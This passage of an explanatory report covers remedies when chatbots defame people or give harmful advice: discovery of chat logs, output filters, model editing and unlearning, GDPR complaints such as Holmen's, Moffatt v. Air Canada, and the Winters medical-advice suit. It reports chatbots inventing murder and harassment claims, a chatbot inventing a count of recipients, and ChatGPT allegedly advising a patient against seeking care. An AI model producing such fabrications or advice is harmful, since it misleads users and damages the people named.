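It would also conceal his name. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the court considered users' privacy adequately protected because the sample was small, OpenAI removed identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the data. In a complaint about a false claim, the identifying details are the evidence, so someone has to search the chats before those details are removed. Users may object to that search. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by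 two users who allege that outside companies read conversations without consent.

The provider could itself search for the name and the accusation, and tell the complainant only how many users received the claim, when, and in which product, without identifying them. OpenAI offered something comparable in the copyright case, but the court ordered it to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider observes that when a company controls the search tools, the other side cannot check whether the results are complete. In a serious case, an independent expert bound to secrecy could repeat the search.

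Old logs are valuable because they show what a model produced before its developer fixed it. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers could not get that evidence by testing today's ChatGPT.

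Without logs, a complainant has to find readers herself. Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) advises plaintiffs to document that people saw the statement, believed it and acted on it. Customers who cancel an order and explain why are excellent witnesses, but they are rare.

### A model's account of its own past answers

Some complainants ask the chatbot who has seen its statements about them. The activist Robby Starbuck did this before suing Google, and his complaint relies on the chatbot's answer, which gave the number of recipients as 2,843,917.

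A figure like this is very weak evidence. A chatbot normally can't access or remember other people's conversations. When asked for a number, it generates a plausible continuation of the conversation, by the same process that produced the false accusation. The figure's precision doesn't make it more reliable. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to trust this figure while distrusting everything else its AI had said about him.

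Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, nevertheless let the allegation stand. At that stage the judge had to accept any allegation that was possible, and nothing before the court ruled out that the software tracked its users. Adams added that it might be difficult later to prove who had received the statements. The chatbot's reply justifies asking Google for its records, including any usage database the chatbot consulted, and those records would be the evidence that settles the question.

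### Who has to prove what

The easiest rule for companies requires the complainant to prove everything. This deters invented complaints, but it means she has to prove facts that only the company has. Music publishers can pay for 15,000 prompts, but a nurse who has just lost a job offer probably can't, and if she tries 50 times, the model may well not repeat the statement.

A fairer rule would require the company to test its model once a complainant provides a plausible record, such as a dated screenshot that includes the prompt. The company would preserve and search the relevant logs, and try several hundred times to reproduce the statement, starting with the complainant's own wording. Software can do most of this cheaply. A company testing its own model might choose prompts that make it look good, so it should disclose the prompts and how many of the attempts reproduced the statement. If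 a newer model doesn't reproduce the statement, that should not defeat a complaint about what the old one produced.

The third possibility is that a company loses if it withholds its logs, much as some dispute bodies issue default decisions. The News Plaintiffs want a version of this, in which the judge would find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of their work, bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and instruct the jury accordingly. Heavy redaction can also amount to withholding logs. The plaintiffs complain that OpenAI made 19 billion redactions in the sample it produced, which the judge called "unusable".

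Applied strictly, this rule would punish companies for deleting chats when users ask them to, and would encourage them to keep everything. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) already allows a judge to tell a jury to presume that lost electronic data was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. A complaint procedure could use a simpler test based on timing. Routine deletion before a complaint arrives would carry no penalty, but deletion or refusal afterwards would count against the company.

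The duty to test suits most complaints, but a company could ignore it without penalty unless the rule on withheld logs also applied. The duty to preserve logs has to begin on the day the complaint arrives. If it began only when the complaint was acknowledged, up to 30 days later, OpenAI might already have erased the chat.

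## Correcting or blocking a false output

Once tests confirm that a model makes a false claim about someone, the provider has to stop the model from repeating it. This is harder than correcting a newspaper article because the model contains no single sentence to change. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepted that ChatGPT's answers come from a vast number of statistical correlations between words, not from a database of facts that OpenAI could easily correct. It also accepted that OpenAI may find it almost impossible to guarantee that a false statement will never return.

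An invented claim is especially hard to trace. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, points out that a hallucination is a new false statement generated by the model, not a copy of an error in its training data. The false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered two of his sons seems to have been a hallucination. If so, OpenAI has no document containing the story to delete.

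A provider can correct or block a false output in six ways: filter the answers, instruct the model, correct the web pages that the model retrieves, edit the model, make it unlearn information, or train a new one. Filtering takes minutes and doesn't change the model, while training a new model takes months. Any of these might stop the model from repeating the false story when asked "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", the question he originally asked, but a good repair must also pass harder tests.

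| Test | Example | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Has Arve Holmen from Trondheim been in prison?" | The answer mentions no conviction |
| Another language | The original question in Norwegian | The same as in English |
| Related fact | "Which Norwegian fathers have received the maximum sentence for murder?" | His name does not appear |
| Routine task | "Write to the school about Holmen's murder conviction" | The model corrects the claim before it offers any help |
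| Namesake | A question about another Arve Holmen | A normal, complete answer |

### Output filters

An output filter is software outside the model. To block the story about Holmen, staff put his name on a list. One filter searches each user's question for the name, and ChatGPT declines to answer if the name appears. Another searches the model's answer and blocks it if it contains the name. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it does this when it cannot correct an inaccuracy.

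Staff can add a name to a filter within minutes, so a filter suits a provisional block while the provider considers the complaint. It also works in every language that spells the name the same way. But an exact-match filter for "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" would miss "Arve H. Holmen" and the name in Cyrillic letters. Blocking the surname alone would also block everyone else called Holmen and the Swedish forestry company of that name. Even a filter for the full name cannot distinguish between people who share it, because it compares only letters.

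A more refined filter uses a second model to judge whether an answer makes the forbidden claim. It could let through an answer about Holmen's home town and block one about a murder, however it is worded. This takes more computing power, and the second model will make mistakes. It might block a news summary explaining that ChatGPT had invented the murders. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can now block single details about a public figure while allowing accurate ones, which a list of names alone could not do.

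A filter does not change the model, so it blocks a false output only in products that use the filter. A filter in ChatGPT may not cover an employer's software built on the same model. If a company publishes a model for download, users can run it without any filter.

#### The names ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to print the name David Mayer. They soon found other names with the same effect, including those of two people ChatGPT had made false claims about. It had falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower, and it had falsely accused Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it lifted that block.

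The blocks stopped the false claims about Hood and Turley. They also stopped every true statement that included their names, such as that Hood had exposed the bribery, and they affected everyone who shared a blocked name. ChatGPT could even break off while summarising an unrelated document because it contained one of the names.

An unexplained refusal also attracts attention, as when users speculated about who David Mayer was and what he might be hiding. In Noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Holmen said he was afraid of people who think "there is no smoke without fire", and some of them might take a refusal to discuss him as a sign that he had done something wrong.

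### Instructions to the model

A provider can also add a hidden instruction to the model's input. Software checks whether a question mentions Holmen and, if so, inserts the instruction before the model answers. The instruction might tell the model to make no claim about crimes without a reliable source, and to say it has no information if it finds nothing. Staff can write such an instruction as quickly as they can add a name to a blocklist.

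OpenAI uses a version of this method, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). When someone has asked for a correction, the company can nudge the model to search the web whenever a user asks about that person. The model then bases its answer on current public information. OpenAI told the regulators that this effectively deals with the risk of inaccurate answers.

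In one of OpenAI's own tests, web access cut GPT-5-Thinking's hallucination rate from 3.7% to 1.0% when it wrote short biographies. However, the subjects were notable people, about whom a search finds plenty of information. Holmen was unknown to the public before his complaint. A search for him today presumably finds mostly news about the false murder story, and a model that summarises those articles carelessly could repeat the accusation.

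Instructions work better than name filters across different wordings and languages, because the model interprets them. They can also distinguish between namesakes if the instruction identifies which Holmen it concerns and the user's question contains some clue. But the software has to recognise the name before it can insert the instruction. A model may also follow an instruction in one conversation and not in another, so an instruction makes the false claim less likely but rarely rules it out.

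*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models on 300 false premises from 21 subject areas, presenting each premise once on its own and once inside an everyday task. Models that reliably corrected a claim when a user asked about it directly often failed to correct it when it was part of a task. A model that correctly denies Holmen's conviction might therefore still write the letter to the school, and a provider that tests only direct questions would miss this failure.

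### Correcting the retrieved source

Sometimes the falsehood comes from a web page that the model retrieved. The complainant or the provider has to identify the page, usually from the links beside the answer. The complainant then asks the publisher to correct it. Afterwards the search engine has to read the page again, or the model may keep receiving the old text. The process can take hours if the publisher cooperates and months if it refuses. In the meantime, the provider can exclude the page from the model's searches.

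OpenAI explains that its removal procedure stops information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, but that people who want it removed from a website or search engine must contact those companies themselves. This is reasonable because OpenAI does not control those pages, but it is a burden for someone who has to write to twenty websites that copied the same article.

Correcting a web page helps with every wording of a question that leads the model to that page, and it helps readers who never use a chatbot. The correction fails if a question in Norwegian leads the model to an uncorrected Norwegian copy, or if the model answers without searching and repeats what it learned in training.

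Apparently no such page existed for Holmen. A page may also be accurate but concern someone else. If a newspaper correctly reports that a different Arve Holmen went to prison, the publisher has nothing to correct. In that case the model has merged two people, and the provider has to make it check details such as age and home town before it combines sources.

Old conversations can also become a source of false claims if a provider trains on them. Noyb (2025) stated in its complaint for Holmen that the chat with the murder story still existed, and noted that ChatGPT feeds users' chats back into training by default. A provider that upholds a complaint should therefore exclude the chats containing the false claim from future training.

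### Model editing

Model editing changes some of the numbers inside a model, called weights, to alter a particular fact that it states. The best-known methods are ROME, from 2022, and its successor MEMIT, from 2023. Both assume that certain layers of the model store links between a subject and facts about it. The software identifies such a layer, calculates a change that makes the subject lead to a different answer, and adds this change to the weights. On a small model the calculation is quick, but checking what else has changed takes much longer.

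Researchers at first judged an edit mainly by whether the model gave the new answer, and the methods did well by that standard. But the edits failed to carry over to related facts. An edited model might answer that Holmen has no criminal record and still include him in a list of Norwegians given the maximum sentence.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited facts in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights, for example changing the element that Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. After editing, the models almost never preferred the original fact, doing so in at most 7.2% of cases for any model and method.

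The researchers then trained a "mask", a grid of ones and zeros that switches off selected weights in the edited layer. With 4.5% to 15.3% of the layer's weights switched off, the models reverted to the original fact in 68% to 82% of edits not used to train the mask. A single mask could not have undone many different edits if every edit had overwritten its own fact.

The original facts had therefore survived. An edit adds a strong signal, later layers give that signal too much weight, and the original fact no longer reaches the answer. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depend heavily on this mechanism. The mechanism also explains why related facts stay the same, because the edit suppresses one answer and leaves the underlying information in place. Other researchers they cite found that edited models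 can return to the original fact when users phrase their prompts to bring it out.

These experiments replaced true facts with false ones, and a repair would do the reverse. The murder story may also be harder to correct because it may never have been a stored fact. If the model generated it because it lacked information, an edit that suppresses "murder" might lead to a false claim of a fraud conviction instead. An edit that makes the model respond that it has no reliable information about Holmen would be better than one that replaces the crime.

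#### Damage to other answers

Editing can affect much more than the intended fact. ROME edits seriously damaged GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three models. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5. In extreme cases it exceeded one million and the model became useless. MEMIT edits did almost no such damage to GPT-2 XL, although the mask reversed them too.

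*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) warns that models may apply edited knowledge too widely or give inconsistent answers when updates conflict. An edited claim about one Arve Holmen might therefore appear in answers about someone else with that name. The study replaced real people with fictional ones in one of its test sets, which was a sensible precaution but limits how much it can show about someone with many real namesakes.

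Providers may now be able to correct many false outputs at once. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, used a small additional network to change how Llama-2 and Mistral models represent particular people and things while answering. They reported that this worked for 10,000 simultaneous edits and preserved the models' general abilities. A provider would still have to test how each correction affects related facts and namesakes.

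OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it may try fine-tuning when it confirms an inaccuracy. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further, here on examples of correct answers. It changes the model less selectively than ROME does, and the correction can cover many wordings and languages if the examples include them. But it shares ROME's basic weakness, because a model can learn to answer questions like those in the examples correctly and still make the old claim elsewhere.

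### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The provider collects examples of what the model should forget, in this case several versions of the murder story, and trains the model to make those texts less likely. The provider usually also trains the model on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. This can take hours or days of computing, far less than training a new model.

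It is hard to tell whether an unlearning method has made a model forget something or merely stop producing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested this by applying several unlearning methods, quantizing the resulting models, and measuring how much of the targeted knowledge remained. Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to fewer possible values (only 16 for a 4-bit weight), which lets it run on cheaper hardware. In one example, the quantized model retained about 89% of the knowledge it was supposed to have forgotten.

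Compression that rounds a model's weights can undo unlearning, because unlearning changes the weights very little to avoid harming other abilities. Suppose the permitted values after rounding are 0.1 apart. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.512 to 0.523, both numbers round to 0.5, so compression removes the change. If the weights lie evenly between the permitted values, a change of size *d* moves a weight to a different value in only a fraction *d*/*s* of cases, where *s* is the distance between values. Here that is 0.011/0.1, or 11%, so about nine in ten of these changes would disappear.

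This is most worrying for models that people can download, because many users compress them to run on their own computers. A provider that runs its own model can test the exact version it offers, but must repeat the tests if it later switches to a compressed version to save money.

OpenAI does not offer unlearning as a remedy. It told the Canadian regulators that removing what a model has learned from particular data "is not currently feasible". Training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, each step depends on the earlier ones, and OpenAI has no record of which data changed which weight. Researchers can still make a model less likely to produce certain texts, so OpenAI's statement is best understood to mean that it cannot reliably remove the influence of particular data. Even perfect removal might not help with an invented claim. If no document contained the murder story, there would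 be no source data to remove, and the model would still tend to invent biographies.

### Retraining

The most thorough fix is to remove false documents from the training data, mask personal details, and train a new model. This takes months and costs far too much to do for a single complaint, but providers regularly replace their models anyway. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. Before training later models, it uses software to mask details such as names and telephone numbers in web pages and licensed data.

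If this software masked Holmen's name everywhere, a new model would have little or nothing to draw on about him. That would protect true private details very well, but it would be less effective against inventions, because a model without information about someone may still make up an answer. OpenAI tested models without web access on facts about people. Accuracy ranged from 15.5% for a small model to 70% for GPT-4.5, with an average of 41%. Some of the remaining answers may have been refusals, but rates this low show that a model relying on training alone can get many facts about people wrong.

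Noyb argued that Holmen could be certain the story was gone only if OpenAI retrained the entire model. Retraining would remove whatever produced the story in the old model, but Holmen still could not be certain, because the new model could invent the same kind of story from the same lack of information. Retraining could also undo earlier repairs, since a fine-tuned correction or an edit applies to one set of weights and the provider has to make it again in the next model.

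### The right to accurate data

European law sets a stricter standard than the providers do. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 18 lets a person who disputes the accuracy of their data demand that the company restrict its use while checking it. Article 19 requires the company to tell recipients of the data about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

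It is unclear how these rules apply to statements that a model makes up. Jansen asks whether every hallucinated statement about an identifiable person is personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. By that test, a crime novel featuring Holmen's name might fall outside the GDPR. The answer Holmen received clearly appeared factual, since it gave his full name, his home town, a date and a prison sentence.

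How accurate personal data must be also depends on why a company uses it. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that it uses personal information to develop and run models that generate relevant text by predicting the next word. If that were the whole purpose, even a false biography could be accurate enough. The regulators looked instead at what OpenAI permits people to do with ChatGPT, such as asking for someone's biography or getting help with assessing job applications. They expected more accuracy for these uses than for writing a wedding speech. The decision applied Canadian law, but its reasoning would also suit the GDPR, because a company should not be able to lower the standard by describing its product in technical terms.

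#### Noyb's two complaints

In April 2024, Noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI's 'hallucinations'* (Meyer, 2024) identified him as Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, who confirmed it. OpenAI had told Schrems that it could not correct the date and could only block data in response to certain prompts.

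The Austrian authority first tried to broker a settlement. In September 2024 it concluded that the case was not for Austria alone, and in January 2025 the complaint reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to Noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The complaint was still pending at the end of 2025.

Noyb filed the second complaint, for Holmen, with the Norwegian authority in March 2025. He had already complained to OpenAI and received what Noyb called a "template-answer". Noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model so that it produces accurate results about him. Noyb also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data, notice to everyone who had received the output, and a fine.

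Noyb tried to keep the case out of Ireland by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office consisted mostly of sales and customer staff and had no real power over the model. This failed, and by June 2025 the Irish authority was in charge. In November 2026, twenty months after filing, Noyb still listed the complaint as pending.

So no European authority has ruled in these cases on whether blocking a false output counts as rectification. Noyb says it does not, because the GDPR covers data inside a company as well as data it discloses, and hiding false data does not correct it. This argument is convincing for a customer database, where the company can find the wrong entry and change it, but less so for a model that stores no sentence about Holmen and generates one only when someone asks. If the model stores no claim that he is a murderer, the only possible rectification may be to reliably prevent that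 answer.

The two complaints also call for different outcomes. Schrems has a true date of birth that ChatGPT can give, so a block leaves him without the correct data he is entitled to under Article 16. Holmen only needs ChatGPT to stop telling the murder story, and an answer that there is no reliable information about him would serve him well.

The Canadian regulators accepted that blocking might be the only workable alternative when correction fails. The federal and Quebec authorities later treated OpenAI's shortcomings in correction and deletion as conditionally resolved, after it had added web searches and begun blocking single details. A European authority could follow them, or it could insist that a company unable to correct statements about people must not generate them. Noyb lawyer Maartje de Graaf took the latter position, saying that technology has to follow the law and not the other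 way around.

### When true information disappears

The public has no interest in keeping a false statement that Holmen killed his sons, but its interests conflict with the harmed person's when the fix removes more than the falsehood. If ChatGPT invents a bribery conviction for a politician and OpenAI responds by blocking her name, voters can no longer use ChatGPT to learn about her record. The politician might be content with that, which is a good reason not to leave the choice of remedy to her alone.

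Search engines have faced a similar problem for years. Under the GDPR, people can ask a search engine to stop listing certain pages when someone searches for their name. Ireland's Data Protection Commission dismissed complaints seeking such removals in 2025 where the public interest outweighed the case for removal, according to Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). It also dismissed complaints about journalism, many about newspaper reports of criminal convictions. In Canada, the privacy commissioner found a limited right to such removals and went to the Federal Court in August 2026 to enforce it against Google. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada stresses in *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) that delisted articles stay online and that other search terms still lead to them.

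A name block in a chatbot is much more drastic than delisting by a search engine. A search engine drops only particular pages from the results for a name, while a chatbot with a name filter gives no information about the person, even if the user asks about something harmless or supplies the document herself. A block also takes less evidence to justify, since OpenAI uses one when it cannot make a narrower correction work, not because the public has no use for the other information about the person.

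Blocking too much can also harm the complainant. A plumber whom a model calls a fraudster wants the accusation to stop, but he still wants the model to mention him when someone asks for a plumber. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that its blocking of single details was a solution for public figures, but private individuals with a business need it just as much.

A provider should therefore choose the narrowest repair that passes the tests. For a public figure, it should block only the false claim and leave the rest of the answer intact. For a private person, it can briefly block the whole name while it works on a better repair, if the person agrees. It should not hide accurate reporting about the error. The public has an interest in learning that ChatGPT invented a murder, and a filter that blocks every answer containing both "Holmen" and "murder" would conceal that.

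Users should also know that information may be missing from an answer. A notice that appears only beside Holmen's name would arouse suspicion. In Europe, Google has long shown a notice under most searches for people's names saying that it may have removed some results. A chatbot could do the same for questions about individuals, without revealing who complained.

### What a company should show before calling an output corrected

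A company should tell the complainant which repair it made. If it added a filter, it should say that it blocked the claim, not that it corrected it, since "corrected" suggests that the model itself now gives accurate answers. It should also list the products and model versions the repair covers. Holmen would want to know whether the repair applies only to ChatGPT or also to other companies' chatbots that use the same model.

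The company should then report how many attempts produced the false claim before and after the repair, using the same prompts and enough attempts to support any error rate it states. One overall figure can hide a failure in a single language, so the company should give separate results for each of the following:

- the complainant's own wording
- paraphrases and misspelled names
- the languages that people around the complainant speak
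- related facts and routine tasks that assume the false claim
- answers with web search on and with it off
- true statements about the complainant and about namesakes, which should still appear

The results for true statements are easy to forget. A model that refuses to answer anything about Holmen would pass all the other tests.

A second model can sort the answers, but staff should read every answer that mentions a crime and a sample of the rest. The complainant should receive the prompts so that she can repeat some of them. If the provider has used editing or unlearning, it should also test any compressed version of the model that it offers, and try prompts designed to bring back the old claim.

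A corrected claim may also return after a new model, a cheaper version or a change in web search, so the company should keep the tests and run them again after each such change. Robby Starbuck alleges in his suit against Google that false statements about him came back. If a claim does return, the complainant should be able to reopen the old complaint with a single message, without having to prove again that the statement is false.

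## Making good the loss of someone who was misled

Correcting a chatbot's answer does not repay a customer who has already spent money because of it. In the best-known decision on a claim for such a loss, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered an airline to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept such requests after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied six days after buying the first. The airline later admitted that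 the chatbot had used "misleading words", but it refused the refund and offered a $200 coupon.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it on written evidence. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the linked page was correct and that its published conditions protected it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) rejected these arguments. He took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers need not check one part of it against another. The airline had not submitted the text of its conditions, so he disregarded them.

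To set the damages, Rivers compared what Moffatt had paid with the bereavement fare. Air Canada produced no evidence of that fare, so he assumed that any evidence it had would not have helped it, and accepted the figure of about $380 per flight that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. With taxes and charges, the two flights should have cost $979.48. He awarded a difference of $650.88, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an arithmetic error.)

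In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the lawyer Barry Sookman describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) warned fellow academics that the decision was low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Both descriptions are fair. The airline never explained how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT's release, so it may not have run on a general-purpose model.

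### Negligent misrepresentation

Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, a claim for loss caused by a careless false statement. The claimant has to prove five elements, which is much easier against an airline whose chatbot misstates the airline's rules than against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot.

| Element | Airline's customer-service chatbot | General-purpose chatbot with a disclaimer |
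|---|---|---|
| The company owed the claimant a duty of care | It sells to her and invites her questions | Disputed, since the provider answers anyone about anything |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | A comparison with the airline's rules proves it | Easy for a wrong fact, harder for bad advice |
| The company was careless | It knows its own rules and can test for them | She has to show what a careful provider would have done differently |
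| She reasonably relied on the statement | She asked the obvious source | The provider told her to check |
| Her reliance caused a loss | Usually the price of a ticket | Often one cause among several |

The passenger who bought a ticket because the airline's chatbot promised a refund could still have trouble proving carelessness. If the airline had tested the chatbot on thousands of questions and found very few errors, it could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Rivers did not have to address that argument. The passenger might do better to claim that the chatbot's answer became part of her contract, because then she would not need to prove carelessness.

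She must also show that she would have acted differently if she had known the truth, such as by buying a refundable ticket or staying at home. In that case, her loss is the price of the ticket. If she would have bought the same ticket anyway, the wrong answer didn't cause her loss.

Now suppose she had asked ChatGPT about the airline's refund rules. Her claim against OpenAI would be weak on duty, because OpenAI does not set the airline's rules and did not sell her the ticket. It would also be weak on reliance, because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) tell users not to rely on an output "as a sole source of truth", and she could have checked the airline's website in a minute. By contrast, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) points out that an invented policy looks real when it reaches a customer through the company's own support channel.

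A disclaimer does not always defeat a claim based on reliance. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. People who search the web receive those summaries without asking for them, so the ruling may not apply to someone who chose to consult a chatbot and accepted its terms.

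### Suits over harmful advice

Besides negligent misrepresentation, people claiming for physical injury can argue ordinary negligence or a defective product, and several have done so against OpenAI.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 22, 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that he began with harmless questions. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025 it was interpreting a prostate test and offering him a treatment plan, and its disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. That summer it advised him to rest in a recliner and not to treat his dizzy spells as serious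 until he had at least eight to ten more. The complaint alleges that blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him on July 13, 2025, and that his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused them.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's response that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. If the allegations are true, that response is weaker against Winters than against someone who asked a single question, because a general warning is much less persuasive when the same product analyzed his X-rays and laboratory results and wrote him a personal recovery plan. However, the complaint also states that his family urged him to seek care. A jury could find him partly at fault for ignoring them, which would reduce any damages under California law.

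In his complaint, Winters also tries to make negligence easier to prove. Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred, and the defendant then has to prove that it took care. Winters relies on the ban on practising medicine without a licence, so a court would have to decide whether a company can practise medicine through software. He also relies on a California law that bars AI systems from implying that a licensed professional is giving the advice. That law took effect on January 1, 2026, more than five months after he fell ill, so it is hard to see how it could apply to his conversations.

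The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that the plaintiff wants money and a halt to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, until independent auditors find it safe. It also describes the case as the first known attempt to hold a general-purpose chatbot liable for bad medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because a family had already sued over a fatal overdose in May, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* reported. OpenAI replied that those conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, which is no defence to a claim for past harm.

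More suits followed in the autumn. One man alleges that unlicensed advice from ChatGPT led to a mental health crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

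No court appears to have decided after a trial whether the provider of a general-purpose chatbot must pay for harmful advice. The closest verdict is about social media. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, reported that in March 2026 a jury held Meta and YouTube responsible for a young woman's mental health problems because of design features such as infinite scroll. Both companies said they would appeal. Lawyers suing AI companies similarly claim that the company designed the chatbot to keep people talking despite the risk. Because this claim doesn't rest on one wrong answer, a warning that answers may contain mistakes is a poor defence.

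Chatbot companies have tried two broader defences. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters and companions, argued that the chatbots' outputs were protected speech. A judge rejected this argument, and the company later settled the case. OpenAI disputes that it owes a duty at all in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn. Winters's position is stronger on this point because he was the user and says he described his symptoms to ChatGPT for months.

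### What users sign away

Even a user with a good claim can recover little if the contract caps damages. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, and someone with a free account $100. Anthropic's consumer terms set the cap at the previous six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, according to ConductAtlas. As written, such a cap would cover a wasted train ticket but almost none of the cost of intensive care.

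The cap applies only as far as the law allows. In California, for example, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or for wilfully injuring someone. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

American users of ChatGPT also agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. A user can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but few people think about lawsuits at that point. Before arbitration, both sides must spend up to 60 days trying to settle. Users also give up class actions, in which many people with small claims sue together. This matters most when a wrong answer costs 10,000 people $50 each, because hardly any of them will bring a case alone.

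Lawyers sometimes respond to such clauses by filing hundreds of separate arbitrations at once, which can cost a company a lot in fees. OpenAI's terms reduce those fees. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service groups the claims into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees, so 500 claims would produce ten sets of fees.

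The terms still allow individual cases in small claims court, so an American with a loss like Moffatt's could sue OpenAI without a lawyer, although the company could still invoke its cap on liability. A third party who was harmed but never opened an account has not agreed to any of these terms.

The airline also has a contract with its provider. Under the usual terms, as summarised in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a company that builds on OpenAI's models must go to arbitration, can recover no more than it paid in the past twelve months, and cannot claim indirect losses. An airline that compensates thousands of passengers may therefore bear most of the cost itself, even if a fault in the model caused the errors. This gives it a good reason to test the chatbot before using it.

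### The EU's new product liability rules

European law will override such caps for some kinds of harm. Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must pay for harm that its defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless, and no contract can limit this liability. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament. Products already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including by a software update, counts as new. An early dispute may be over whether putting a new model in ChatGPT is a substantial modification.

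The directive establishes that software, including an AI system used over the internet, is a product and that an AI provider is its manufacturer. It covers free services too. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a warning cannot make an unsafe product safe. If an airline or the maker of a health app builds a defective model into its own product, the injured person can claim the full amount from either that company or the model's provider.

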